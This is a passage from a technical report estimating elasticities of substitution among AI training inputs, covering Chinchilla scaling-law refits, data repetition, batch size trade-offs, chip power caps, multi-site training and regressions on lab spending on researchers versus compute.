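"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) models a language model's loss as L = L₀ + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, and A, B, a and b are constants. To test the paper's conclusions, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion parameters and was trained on more than four times as many tokens, and it beat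 Gopher on a wide range of tests.

Every combination of N and D with the same value of A/N^a + B/D^b lies on one isoquant. Let g be the gain from 1% more parameters divided by the gain from 1% more tokens, which is (aA/N^a)/(bB/D^b). If a developer adds 1% to the parameters, the loss stays the same with g% fewer tokens, so the ratio of parameters to tokens rises by (1 + g)%. The marginal product of parameters falls by (1 + a)%, and that of tokens rises by (1 + b)g%. Dividing the change in the ratio by the change in relative marginal products gives

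$$\sigma = \frac{1+g}{(1+a)+(1+b)g}$$

When data is very scarce, g is close to zero and σ approaches 1/(1 + a). When parameters are very scarce, σ approaches 1/(1 + b). With the original exponents, a = 0.339 and b = 0.285, σ lies between 0.75 and 0.78. If the exponents were equal, the formula would be an exact CES function with ρ = −a. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses this case to show that, with both exponents near 0.35, Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter implies that B is about 2.85 times A. With those exponents, σ is about 0.74 at every mix of data and parameters.

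The original exponents were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the runs from the colours of the points in one of DeepMind's charts and refitted the formula. The new fit gave a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, which puts σ between 0.73 and 0.74. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over runs instead of adding them up. The early stop also explains the original fit's very narrow confidence intervals, which would have required about 600,000 runs. The original exponents imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refitted ones imply about 20, the ratio DeepMind used. The correction changes the recommended model size a great deal but barely changes σ.

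Any positive exponents make σ less than 1 in this formula, so the experiments could not have found that parameters and tokens are substitutes. They could only have found that the formula fits badly. It does fit badly in places, according to Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*. The Chinchilla formula adds a term for model size to a term for data, so the benefit of a larger model doesn't depend on how much data it sees. Videau and colleagues, who work at Meta, found that in real runs it does, and that the formula's errors are largest where N and D are most unbalanced. They raise the sum to a power k:

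$$L = L_0 + \left(\frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}\right)^k$$

The outer power does not change which combinations of N and D are equally good, so the expression for σ still holds, but the best-fitting a and b change. On Meta's 134 runs, the Chinchilla formula gives a σ of 0.75 to 0.76 and the coupled formula gives 0.58 to 0.61. On Farseer, a larger public set of runs, σ falls from about 0.80 to between 0.72 and 0.76. The coupled formula also predicted three larger Meta runs with an average error of 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for the Chinchilla formula. On DeepMind's original runs, however, k was close to 1 and the two formulas did about equally well, so the lower σ may be a property of Meta's data and architecture.

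Even with the formula settled, many different exponents fit the data about equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs and looked for every fit at least as good as the one the standard procedure returns. They then extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The resulting estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of this spread comes from a poor search, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest achievable. But in artificial data, two fits within 1% of the lowest error still differed 75-fold. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.02 on each exponent, or only about 0.01 on σ. This understates the uncertainty because it assumes the formula is correct.

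### Compute and data

A developer buys compute and data, which together determine the number of parameters, N = F/(6D), where F is the compute of the run and D is the number of training tokens. At a given compute, more tokens therefore mean a smaller model. Extra data is useful only while g is below 1. At g = 1, the compute-optimal mix, the gain from more tokens exactly cancels the loss from a smaller model.

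On an isoquant for F and D, raising data by 1% lets the developer cut compute by (1 − g)/g percent. The ratio of data to compute then rises by 1/g percent. The gain from 1% more compute rises by a/g percent, and the net gain from 1% more data falls by (a + b)/(1 − g) percent. Combining these changes gives

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1+a+(a+b)\dfrac{g}{1-g}}$$

As the mix approaches the optimum, g approaches 1 and σ falls to zero. When data is extremely scarce, g approaches zero and σ rises towards its upper limit of 1/(1 + a), which is 0.74 with the refitted exponents. Past the optimum, a developer would leave the extra data unused, just as it would leave spare chips unused under fixed proportions.

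A small shortage of data at the optimum barely raises the loss, even though σ is zero there, because data's marginal product is also zero. The table shows how much more compute a developer needs to reach the same loss with less data, starting from the compute-optimal mix. The σ column uses the refitted exponents, and the last column uses the coupled formula on Meta's runs.

| Data, as a share of the optimum | σ at that mix | Compute needed, refitted Chinchilla | Compute needed, coupled formula |
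|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 33% | 0.57 | 2.1 | impossible |
| 25% | 0.64 | 4.3 | impossible |
| 20% | 0.69 | 12 | impossible |

Under the refit, a developer with less than 14% of the optimal amount of data can't reach the same loss with any amount of compute. Under the coupled formula, this stuck-input limit is 37%. A developer with a third of the optimal data therefore needs twice the compute under the refit, where σ is about 0.74, but can't reach the target at all under the coupled formula, where σ is about 0.60.

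### Repeated and synthetic data

The table assumes that the model sees each token once. A developer can also train on the same text several times, which uses compute but no new data. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of this repetition in about 400 training runs, using models with up to 9 billion parameters. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), they found that training on the same text for up to about four passes, or epochs, is almost as good as training on new text. Further passes help until about 16, and the gains end at around 40.

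Their formula replaces D with an effective amount of data. If a model sees U unique tokens t times, then

$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1+R\left(1-e^{-(t-1)/R}\right)\right], \qquad R \approx 15.4$$

Training for four epochs is worth 3.7 times the unique data, and training for 16 epochs is worth 10.6 times. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) stresses that the formula has a ceiling of 16.4 times the unique data with this R.

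Doubling both the tokens processed and the unique tokens doubles effective data, so this production function has constant returns to scale, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, can be found by differentiation. Between tokens processed and unique tokens, σ is 0.45 at four epochs, 0.44 at ten and 0.30 at forty. Repeating data still works despite these low values, because at four epochs a 1% cut in unique data lowers effective data by only 0.12%. Gas in Germany similarly had a low σ but made up a small share of spending.

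Muennighoff and colleagues also found that repeated data supports a large model less well than new data. Their full formula discounts parameters beyond the number that the unique data would normally justify. Combining it with the refitted Chinchilla exponents gives much smaller increases in compute than the table. A developer with half the ideal data needs about 7% more compute instead of 26%, and one with a quarter needs about 40% more instead of more than four times as much. Because of the discount on parameters, the threshold below which no amount of compute can make up for the missing data falls only from about 14% of the ideal data to about 10%. These figures are rough because they combine two separately fitted formulas.

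In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that formulas which add separate terms for model size and data are wrong when data repeats. Their own formula couples the two and fits such runs much better. They also estimate that hiding random parts of the text during training has about the same effect as having 1.3 times as much unique data, which an economist would call data-saving technical progress. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies a later stage of training, and reports that repeating data works better than adding more when a model is fine-tuned to imitate long worked solutions.

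Instead of training on a text again, a developer can have a model rewrite it. Generating a token takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter and training on one takes 6, so each synthetic token takes 8 if the writing model is as large as the model in training. If synthetic text were as good as human text, even a developer with almost no human text would need only a third more compute. Epoch AI's rough guess is higher, at twice the compute, partly because chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it and developers discard much of what they generate.

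In 2024, Pratyush Maini and colleagues had a language model rephrase web pages, and found that training on a mixture of the original and rephrased text was about three times faster. In its 2025 report on Kimi K2, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI compared rewriting with repetition, which both use compute to get more from the same facts. A model answered about 24% of a set of factual questions correctly after ten epochs of the same encyclopedia text, and about 29% after seeing ten different rewritings once each.

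Rewriting a text cannot add facts that the text lacks. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, argue that synthetic data can replace real data to some extent but not for unusual cases and new subjects, and that nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between them. Two experiments from 2024 also suggest that substitution is limited. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that models get worse when each generation trains on the previous one's output. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that this decline largely stops if developers add synthetic text to the original data instead of replacing it. The two kinds of text therefore seem to be good substitutes while a developer still has plenty of real text and poor ones when it has very little, which a single σ would not describe.

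### Steps and examples

In each training step, the model processes a batch of examples and then updates its parameters once. Because the steps run one after another, a developer with more chips saves time by using larger batches and fewer steps, but this usually requires more examples in total.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explained how much more. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the direction in which the parameters should move, so doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step. Once the batch is large enough for the estimate to be accurate, making it larger wastes compute. Write S for the number of steps and E for the number of examples needed to reach a given loss, and S_min and E_min for the smallest possible values of each. Their curve is

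$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}}-1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}}-1\right)=1$$

Multiplying out the brackets cancels the 1 on each side and leaves SE/(S_min E_min) = S/S_min + E/E_min. Dividing through by the left-hand side gives

$$\frac{S_{\min}}{S}+\frac{E_{\min}}{E}=1$$

This is a CES isoquant with ρ = −1, so σ = 0.5. It is the same rule as 2CP/(C + P), the first example in this report. A run at the critical batch size, E_min/S_min, uses twice the minimum steps and twice the minimum examples. A run that takes 4 times the minimum steps needs 1.33 times the minimum examples, and one that takes 1.25 times the minimum steps needs 5 times the minimum examples.

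The value of 0.5 comes from the theory, which assumes a constant batch size and a simple model of the noise, so the experiments test the shape of the curve. McCandlish and colleagues tested it on eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and video games. Their noise measure predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten, and the benefit of larger batches fell off as expected. *Power Lines* (2025) found that a curve for the same trade-off between steps and tokens fits well across model sizes and target losses.

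Training on more examples also requires more data, unless the developer repeats some of it. A developer short of both time and text therefore can't use larger batches to save time without making the text shortage worse.

Newer experiments have moved this curve and changed its shape. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size directly and found that it changes over training in the same way for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. When they started with small batches and enlarged them as the critical size grew, a 1-billion-parameter model reached a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps. The original curve assumes a constant batch size, so it overstates the steps needed by a run with a well-chosen batch size schedule.

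A better optimizer, the rule that turns each batch into an update, also shifts the curve. *Muon* (2025) reports that the Muon optimizer reaches the same loss as AdamW, the usual choice, with 10% to 15% fewer tokens, and that this advantage stays the same or grows with larger batches. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model also reached its target in less time with Muon. Comparing a worse optimizer at small batches with a better one at large batches would count this improvement as substitution and overestimate σ.

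Estimates of the right-hand end of the curve, where batches are smallest, have also changed. Under McCandlish's formula, the smallest possible batch always uses the fewest examples. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a three-term formula in which very small batches are also inefficient, and calculates a range of batch sizes that waste less than 5% of compute. Within that range, a developer can cut the number of steps with little extra compute. In a small run on 10.4 billion tokens, *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) raised the batch from 256,000 to 2 million tokens, which cut the steps from about 40,000 to 5,000 and changed the loss by no more than 0.004. Every batch size in this test was below the critical one, so the test shows how wide the low-waste range is but does not measure σ beyond it.

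Li and Maddison (2026) predict test loss from model size, batch size and the number of steps with a single formula in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*. They used it to choose the best mix of the three under a limit on compute plus another limit on time, memory or data, and the choices came close to the best runs they had measured. This is the closest anyone has come to estimating a production function with several inputs from training runs. But their models had at most 2 billion parameters, and they used the product of model size and steps as a crude proxy for time.

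### Chips and power

The owner of a chip can limit its power draw and measure how much it slows down. The relationship between speed and power gives σ, the elasticity of substitution between chips and power, because a run's size is the number of chips times the speed of each one. Measuring σ takes at least three power levels, because it depends on the curvature of that relationship.

Nvidia's Blackwell chip provides three levels, because the company announced the same design in 700-watt, 1,000-watt and 1,200-watt versions. Their peak speeds at low precision are in the ratio 7 : 9 : 10. Solving the clock-speed model from earlier in this report for φ, the share of full power that does not depend on speed, gives

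$$\varphi = \frac{r-s^3}{1-s^3}$$

where r is power and s is speed, both relative to the 1,200-watt version. The 1,000-watt version gives φ = 0.38 and the 700-watt version gives 0.37, so the cube rule describes this chip well. With φ = 0.375, the formula σ = 1 − 3φ/(2r) gives 0.44 at 1,200 watts, 0.33 at 1,000 watts and 0.04 at 700 watts. At 700 watts the chip is almost at its most efficient speed, where it does 20% more work per watt than at full power.

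These are advertised peak speeds, rounded to whole numbers, not measurements of training. They also leave out the power used by the rest of the data centre. Suppose each chip needs another 500 watts for networking, processors and other hardware, regardless of its speed, which is roughly what Nvidia's 72-chip racks imply at about 120 kilowatts each. Then φ rises to 0.56 and σ at full power falls to 0.16. The developer with four times Llama's chips and twice its power gets a run 2.05 times the size, compared with 2.4 times if only the chips draw power and 2 times under fixed proportions.

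Measurements of real training look more favourable at first. In 2022, Joseph McDonald and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Northeastern University limited older 250-watt Nvidia chips to 150 watts while training BERT, a small language model. The run took 82 hours instead of 80 and used about 15% less energy, so average power fell by about 17% and speed by only 2.4%. Under the cube rule, even a chip with no fixed power draw would have lost 6% of its speed. The loss was probably smaller because the chip often waited for data from memory, and a lower clock speed doesn't slow training during a wait.

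This experiment can't determine σ, because a single power cap gives one equation for two unknowns, σ and power's share parameter. A CES function matches the result with σ = 0.09 if the share parameter is 5%, σ = 0.25 if it is 10%, and σ = 1 if it is 13%. Nvidia's 2025 claims for Blackwell have the same problem. The company says that its power-saving settings cut energy use by up to 15% while keeping more than 97% of performance, and that a data centre with a fixed power supply can get up to 13% more work done by using these settings and adding chips.

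These results suggest that a developer can cut the power to each chip by 15% to 20% with little loss of speed. With deeper cuts, speed falls faster, and at around 60% of full power, slowing the chip further no longer saves energy per operation. The advertised speeds of the three Blackwell versions give the best available estimates of σ near full power, about 0.15 for a whole data centre and 0.45 for the chip alone.

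Many developers will already have made the reductions in power caps that slow training only a little. If a data centre is short of power, its owner will probably have lowered the caps before the next run begins. A forecast based on the power actually drawn in recent runs would therefore already include the saving.

### Power at more than one site

A developer who can't get more power at one site can train a model across several. Epoch AI estimates that by 2030 a single campus could have 1 to 5 gigawatts, while a network of American data centres could give one developer 2 to 45 gigawatts. It also thinks Google probably trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across more than one data centre. Training across sites replaces power at one site with power at another and leaves chips per megawatt unchanged.

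With ordinary training, the sites must exchange information at every step. Epoch AI estimates that this would need connections of 4 to 20 petabits per second for the largest runs, in line with existing trends for data centres. Low-communication training avoids most of this traffic. In DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The sites then average the changes to their copies and resume training from the result. In the original experiments, with models of up to 400 million parameters, DiLoCo used 500 times less communication than ordinary training and reached a similar loss.

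In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens, using chips spread over three continents. Prime Intellect reported that the chips spent 83% of their time computing, or 96% when all of them were in the United States. If distance reduces a remote site's contribution to a constant fraction e of what it would otherwise be, the size of the run is proportional to P₁ + eP₂, where P₁ and P₂ are the power at the local and remote sites. The isoquants are straight lines, so σ between the sites is infinite, and distance only makes remote power less productive. With e = 0.83, adding a remote site of equal size makes the run 1.83 times as large.

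The 83% figure measures how busy the chips were, not how much the model learned from each FLOP. Training separate copies and averaging them can require more tokens to reach the same loss, especially with many sites, so the true e may be lower. In 2025, Zachary Charles and colleagues at Google found that DiLoCo did better relative to ordinary training as models grew. That is encouraging, but their models had at most 10 billion parameters. By the usual formula, INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one eight-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

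Low-communication training is also subject to the trade-off between steps and examples. Eight sites that each train a copy of the model on different data process eight batches at once, much like a single site with a batch eight times as large. If one site's batch was already close to the critical size, the other sites contribute less to training than their share of the power. Adding sites would then run into the same latency limit as adding chips at one site.

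### From small runs to frontier runs and reinforcement learning

DeepMind's comparisons at fixed compute budgets went up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and Grok 4's training run was about 170,000 times larger. Li and Maddison tested how well formulas fitted to small training runs predict larger ones. The Chinchilla formula predicted about as well as their own for runs up to 20 times larger than the largest run used for fitting, but much worse from about 100 times. Their own formula remained accurate up to 4,000 times, which is still far less than the gap between DeepMind's experiments and today's frontier models.

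Errors in predicted loss don't translate one for one into errors in σ, and some of the isoquants' shape does seem to carry over. The critical batch size behaves similarly at 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the additive formula's σ stays between 0.73 and 0.81 in every data set mentioned here. The evidence is weakest for very unbalanced mixes, where it matters most. Developers will rarely train a large model with a fifth of the ideal data as an experiment, and Videau and colleagues found the largest errors at unbalanced mixes.

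For chips and power, researchers can measure a single chip, and the same physics applies in a cluster of any size. The share of power that goes to networks and cooling changes with scale, as does the time chips spend waiting for one another. Researchers can measure both on a few thousand chips, so the extrapolation is much shorter than for data.

There is less evidence about reinforcement learning. Compute creates most of the data at this stage, and the scarce input becomes good tasks with answers that a program can check. In 2025, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues at Meta and several universities used more than 400,000 chip-hours on reinforcement learning for language models. They found that the success rate follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows and levels off at a ceiling, so the Chinchilla exponents cannot be applied to reinforcement learning. A production function with σ below 1 also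 levels off when other inputs, such as the tasks and the starting model, stay fixed. But so do many other functions, and Khatri and colleagues did not vary those inputs in a way that would reveal σ.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the trade-off between training steps and examples for reinforcement learning in games. Agents playing Dota 2 could use batches of more than a million time steps, compared with thousands for simple Atari games. Harder tasks give noisier feedback, so the critical batch is larger and a developer can use more chips before returns fall. If that holds for language models, extra chips can shorten reinforcement learning more than they shorten ordinary training. Language models also have a delay that these game agents did not, because they write each attempt one token at a time. A task that needs a very long answer therefore sets a minimum time for every training step,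 however many chips the developer adds.

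## Estimates from the spending of AI developers

Economists have also estimated σ from records of AI development. The inputs in these studies are researchers and compute, and the output is better algorithms or models, so none of them measures σ between chips and power. Substitution between researchers and compute affects the size of training runs only indirectly. Experiments and final runs use the same chips, so a laboratory that needs fewer experiments has more chips for training, and better algorithms raise the effective compute of any run.

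### Evidence from computer-vision papers

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) collected 151 deep-learning models published between 2012 and 2021. Each was built for one of two standard tests, naming the object in a photograph or locating several objects in one.

Besiroglu and colleagues measured output by how far a paper improved on the earlier models that its field used as a baseline. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so they used the odds of a correct answer, and an improvement from 80% to 90% counts as a rise in the odds from 4 to 9. For compute, they estimated the FLOP used to train each model. A count of authors ignores skill, so they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict citations and journal rank from the authors' track records. They designed the network to compress its information about the authors into a single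 number, which they used to measure the team's human capital.

Across both tests, 1% more compute was associated with 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human capital with 0.28% to 0.30% faster progress. If σ = 1, a firm that minimises its costs divides its budget in proportion to these two figures. Depending on the test and the regression, compute would get 29% to 44% of the budget, compared with 3% to 20% for equipment in most American science and engineering.

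They then tested whether σ really is 1, using the translog function, an approximation to the CES function that is accurate when σ is close to 1. With c for compute and s for human capital, both relative to a reference point, and π for compute's share, it is

$$\ln Y \approx \pi\ln c + (1-\pi)\ln s + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,\pi(1-\pi)\left(\ln c-\ln s\right)^2$$

The first two terms are the Cobb-Douglas function. The third measures how much an unbalanced mix of inputs lowers output. With ρ = −0.4 and π = 0.35, a tenfold imbalance lowers output by 21% relative to Cobb-Douglas. Because ρ multiplies a measurable quantity, it can be estimated with an ordinary linear regression. Besiroglu and colleagues repeated the estimate on 10,000 random resamples of the data. The estimates of σ clustered tightly around 1 and were slightly above it in the tests with the most data.

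This design avoids two problems of the capital-labour literature. It compares papers from the same period, so progress shared across the field does not affect the result, and it does not require prices. But the translog approximation biases low values of σ towards 1 when the inputs are far out of balance. With equal shares and a thousandfold imbalance, a translog function with σ = 0.64 gives the same output as a CES function with σ = 0.2. Strong complementarity would still have produced estimates noticeably below 1, so the actual estimates are evidence against it in these papers.

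These estimates are weaker evidence about a modern laboratory. The data include the compute used to train the published model but not the compute used in earlier experiments. Human capital has no natural unit, so the gap between a team that scores 1 and a team that scores 2 is arbitrary, and a different scale would give a different σ. The data also omit failed ideas, because researchers rarely publish them.

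Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, assumed σ = 1 for the whole field of AI instead of estimating it, which makes the exponent on compute equal to its share of cost. They took a value of 0.20 from American research and development organisations, which spend about 80% of their value added on pay. An exponent of 0.20 explains why AI papers and patents have doubled about every ten years while computing resources have doubled every two. But performance on machine-learning benchmarks has doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. A good fit to smooth trends also doesn't show that σ = 1, because another value combined with biased progress could fit them equally well.

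### Four laboratories, two specifications

Whitfill and Wu collected yearly figures through 2024 for four frontier AI companies: DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. These periods add up to 25 firm-years, but Whitfill and Wu report 27 in their regressions. They ran the first-order-condition regression on research compute per employee and the wage relative to the price of compute. Each firm had its own constant, so only changes within a firm over time affect the estimate of σ.

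Little of the data came directly from the companies. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. They took average pay from DeepMind's accounts for 2014 to 2023 and from OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018, when OpenAI was a non-profit. For other years and firms, they estimated pay from job advertisements, salary websites, visa records and news reports. To get the price of compute, they divided the rental price of the chips each firm was probably using, such as A100s for OpenAI in 2022 and H100s in 2024, by the FLOP those chips can perform.

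No figures for research compute were available for most years, so Whitfill and Wu estimated each firm's research compute in a given year as a third of the total training compute of its models, using Epoch AI's database. They based this ratio on a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

Their first specification uses raw research compute as an input. The second replaces it with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments at or near the scale of the newest model. This allows for the possibility that researchers learn little from tests on models far smaller than the one they plan to train. If K is a firm's research compute and T its training compute, the number of such experiments is proportional to K/T. With H for headcount, w for the wage and r for the price of a FLOP, the regression becomes

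$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \text{constant} + \sigma\ln\frac{w}{r} + (1-\sigma)\ln T$$

The two specifications gave opposite results, and neither result changed much in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks. The standard errors, in brackets, allow for uncertainty in the data in every row except the last.

| Sample or method | Firm-years | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
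| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Compute prices adjusted | 27 | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean fixed proportions. Its 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.7, so it is also compatible with the estimates for capital and labour. With adjusted compute prices, the first specification gives 0.89, which makes compute and researchers weak complements instead of strong substitutes, although Whitfill and Wu call the results of all their checks qualitatively similar.

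### Why the two specifications disagree

The price of a FLOP fell while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose. An example with rough growth rates shows how this difference reverses the answer. Suppose that in one year a laboratory's training compute grows 4.5-fold, its headcount grows 2.5-fold, and pay stays the same. The price of a FLOP falls by 27%, the annual decline that Luduvice and Pinheiro found for AI chips. Research compute stays at a third of training compute, so it also grows 4.5-fold.

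Research compute per employee then rises 1.8-fold, and the wage relative to the price of a FLOP rises 1.37-fold. The elasticity of substitution is the ratio of the logarithms of these changes, σ = ln 1.8 / ln 1.37 ≈ 1.9. The firm seems to respond strongly when compute becomes cheaper relative to labor.

Each near-frontier experiment now needs 4.5 times as much compute and costs 3.3 times as much, even though FLOP are cheaper. The number of experiments hasn't changed, but the number per employee has fallen to 0.4 times its former level, and the wage relative to the price of an experiment has fallen to 0.3 times. This gives σ = ln 0.4 / ln 0.3 ≈ 0.8, so the firm seems to respond only weakly when experiments become more expensive.

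Both calculations use the same spending figures, in which compute spending grew 3.3-fold and the wage bill 2.5-fold, so compute's share rose. This implies that σ is above 1 if compute's price fell and below 1 if its price rose. The disagreement is therefore about which price to use.

The example gives a σ of 0.8 for near-frontier experiments, far from the regression's −0.10. In the example, the relative price of an experiment is a single number. The regression has separate coefficients on w/r and T and estimates σ from the first alone, although in theory both coefficients depend on the same σ.

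The assumption that research compute, K, is always a third of training compute, T, also puts training compute on both sides of the equation. Moving it to one side leaves a regression of headcount on the relative wage and training compute. The estimate of −0.10 then means that, at a given level of training compute, a 1% higher relative wage went with about 0.1% more staff. It does not show how many experiments each employee ran. The model explains 98% of the variation partly because training compute is on both sides.

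Whitfill and Wu mention an argument for the second specification. Adding training compute to the regression changes the coefficient on the relative wage, which should not happen if raw compute is the right input. But the added variable is three times the numerator of the quantity being explained, so adding it would change the coefficient whichever specification was correct.

### The one-third assumption and other weaknesses

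Whitfill and Wu call research compute the coarsest of their variables. The size of the ratio of research compute to training compute does not matter, and it could differ between firms, because each firm's constant would account for the difference. But a ratio that changed over time would bias the estimates. If research compute in the example fell by 20% a year relative to training compute, the first specification would give σ = 1.2 and the second 0.96, both close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1. If the ratio rose by 20% a year, they would give 2.4 and 0.6.

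Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments and to training that did not end up in a public model. If that 90% counts as research compute, research compute is nine times training compute, whereas The Information's figure implies a third. The Information probably counts much experimental training as training, so the two figures may not contradict each other. But the ratio depends heavily on definitions, and no one has published it for each year.

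The totals are also too small. By Whitfill and Wu's method, OpenAI used about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of research compute in 2024, which would cost roughly $30 million to rent, but it reportedly spent about $1 billion on research compute. As with the ratio, a constant error would not bias the estimated elasticity.

Better algorithms can bias estimates of σ, a problem that also arose for capital and labour. If they make each FLOP of research compute more productive, compute is effectively cheaper and more plentiful than in the raw figures. Correcting for this adds the same amount to the logarithms of the input ratio and the price ratio, which moves σ towards 1. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as implied by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, σ for raw compute in the example falls from 1.9 to 1.2. The second specification is unaffected, because better algorithms raise the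 effective compute of experiments and of the final run equally.

Wages and hiring may also move together even if firms do not respond to prices. If AI researchers become more productive, for example, their pay rises and so does the compute that each of them can use. To deal with this, Whitfill and Wu used only the part of the relative wage predicted by local pay for skilled workers, which barely changed the results. Still, the AI boom may itself raise local pay in places such as San Francisco, and local pay was only a borderline predictor of the relative wage in the second specification.

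Finally, the regression assumes that each laboratory used the cheapest mix of staff and compute every year. A company that doubles or triples its headcount annually is limited by how fast it can recruit and train people, and a company waiting for chips to arrive can't buy its preferred amount at any price. Either constraint would break the link between prices and the input mix. With only four firms, the usual standard errors are also likely to be too small.

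### Borrowing a value from manufacturing

The debate over how much AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress with a fixed supply of chips has relied partly on values from other industries, because there is no reliable direct estimate. Researchers at Epoch AI argued that compute and insight are probably complements, as inputs often are elsewhere in the economy. They cited a 2014 version of Oberfield and Raval's work on American manufacturing, which estimated σ at 0.7, or ρ at about −0.4. They concluded that with such a value, any acceleration from software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

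Forethought reconstructed the argument with a CES function in which compute and research labour have equal shares. The table shows how many times faster than today software would improve if research labour increased and compute stayed the same.

| ρ | σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 100,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
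| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no limit |

The limit of 5.7 for ρ = −0.4 is Forethought's own estimate, because the Epoch AI researchers gave no exact limit. The limit would be lower if compute had more than half the weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute made up the rest, the limit would be 2.8.

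The first column of results differs little from row to row. Ten times the labour speeds up research 2.5 times at ρ = −0.4 and 3.2 times under Cobb-Douglas, so it is hard to distinguish the values of ρ using evidence from ordinary changes in staffing. The results differ greatly only in the columns on the right, where no one has data. Forethought objects to this extrapolation but gives more weight to its own argument that a limit of 6 is implausibly low, so it prefers a ρ between −0.2 and 0.

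Forethought gives further reasons why inputs might be easier to substitute in AI research than in a factory. Estimates of σ for capital and labour rely on changes in the number of workers, whereas AI systems might also become smarter and faster. It also cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be 6 times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If better researchers simply count as more labour, that guess exceeds the limit of 5.7. However, eight guesses are weak evidence, and researchers may overrate the value of talent.

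Forethought also argues that there are several routes to better AI, such as extrapolating from small experiments, designing better ones, or improving the software around a model. Each route could have its own ρ, and developers would choose the route least limited by compute. Similarly, in Jones's list of techniques, a choice between rigid methods gives a flexible production function. The argument fails if every route eventually needs large experiments.

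The history of the field gives a more direct test. By a rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew about a hundred-million-fold in the thirteen years after 2012, while the number of researchers grew perhaps a thousandfold, so compute per researcher grew about 100,000-fold. In a CES function with unchanged shares, the ratio of compute spending to wages changes by that factor raised to the power ρ. With ρ = −0.4, the ratio should have fallen a hundredfold. If laboratories now spend two dollars on compute for each dollar of salary, they should have spent two hundred in 2012. But AlexNet, the model that started the deep-learning boom that year, was trained on two consumer graphics cards, which cost far less than its developers' time.

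This is strong evidence against a low σ for raw compute if the technology did not change. But σ could still be low if methods became more compute-intensive over the same period, perhaps because developers discovered that larger models work better. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez showed that some path of biased progress can reconcile almost any σ with such a history.

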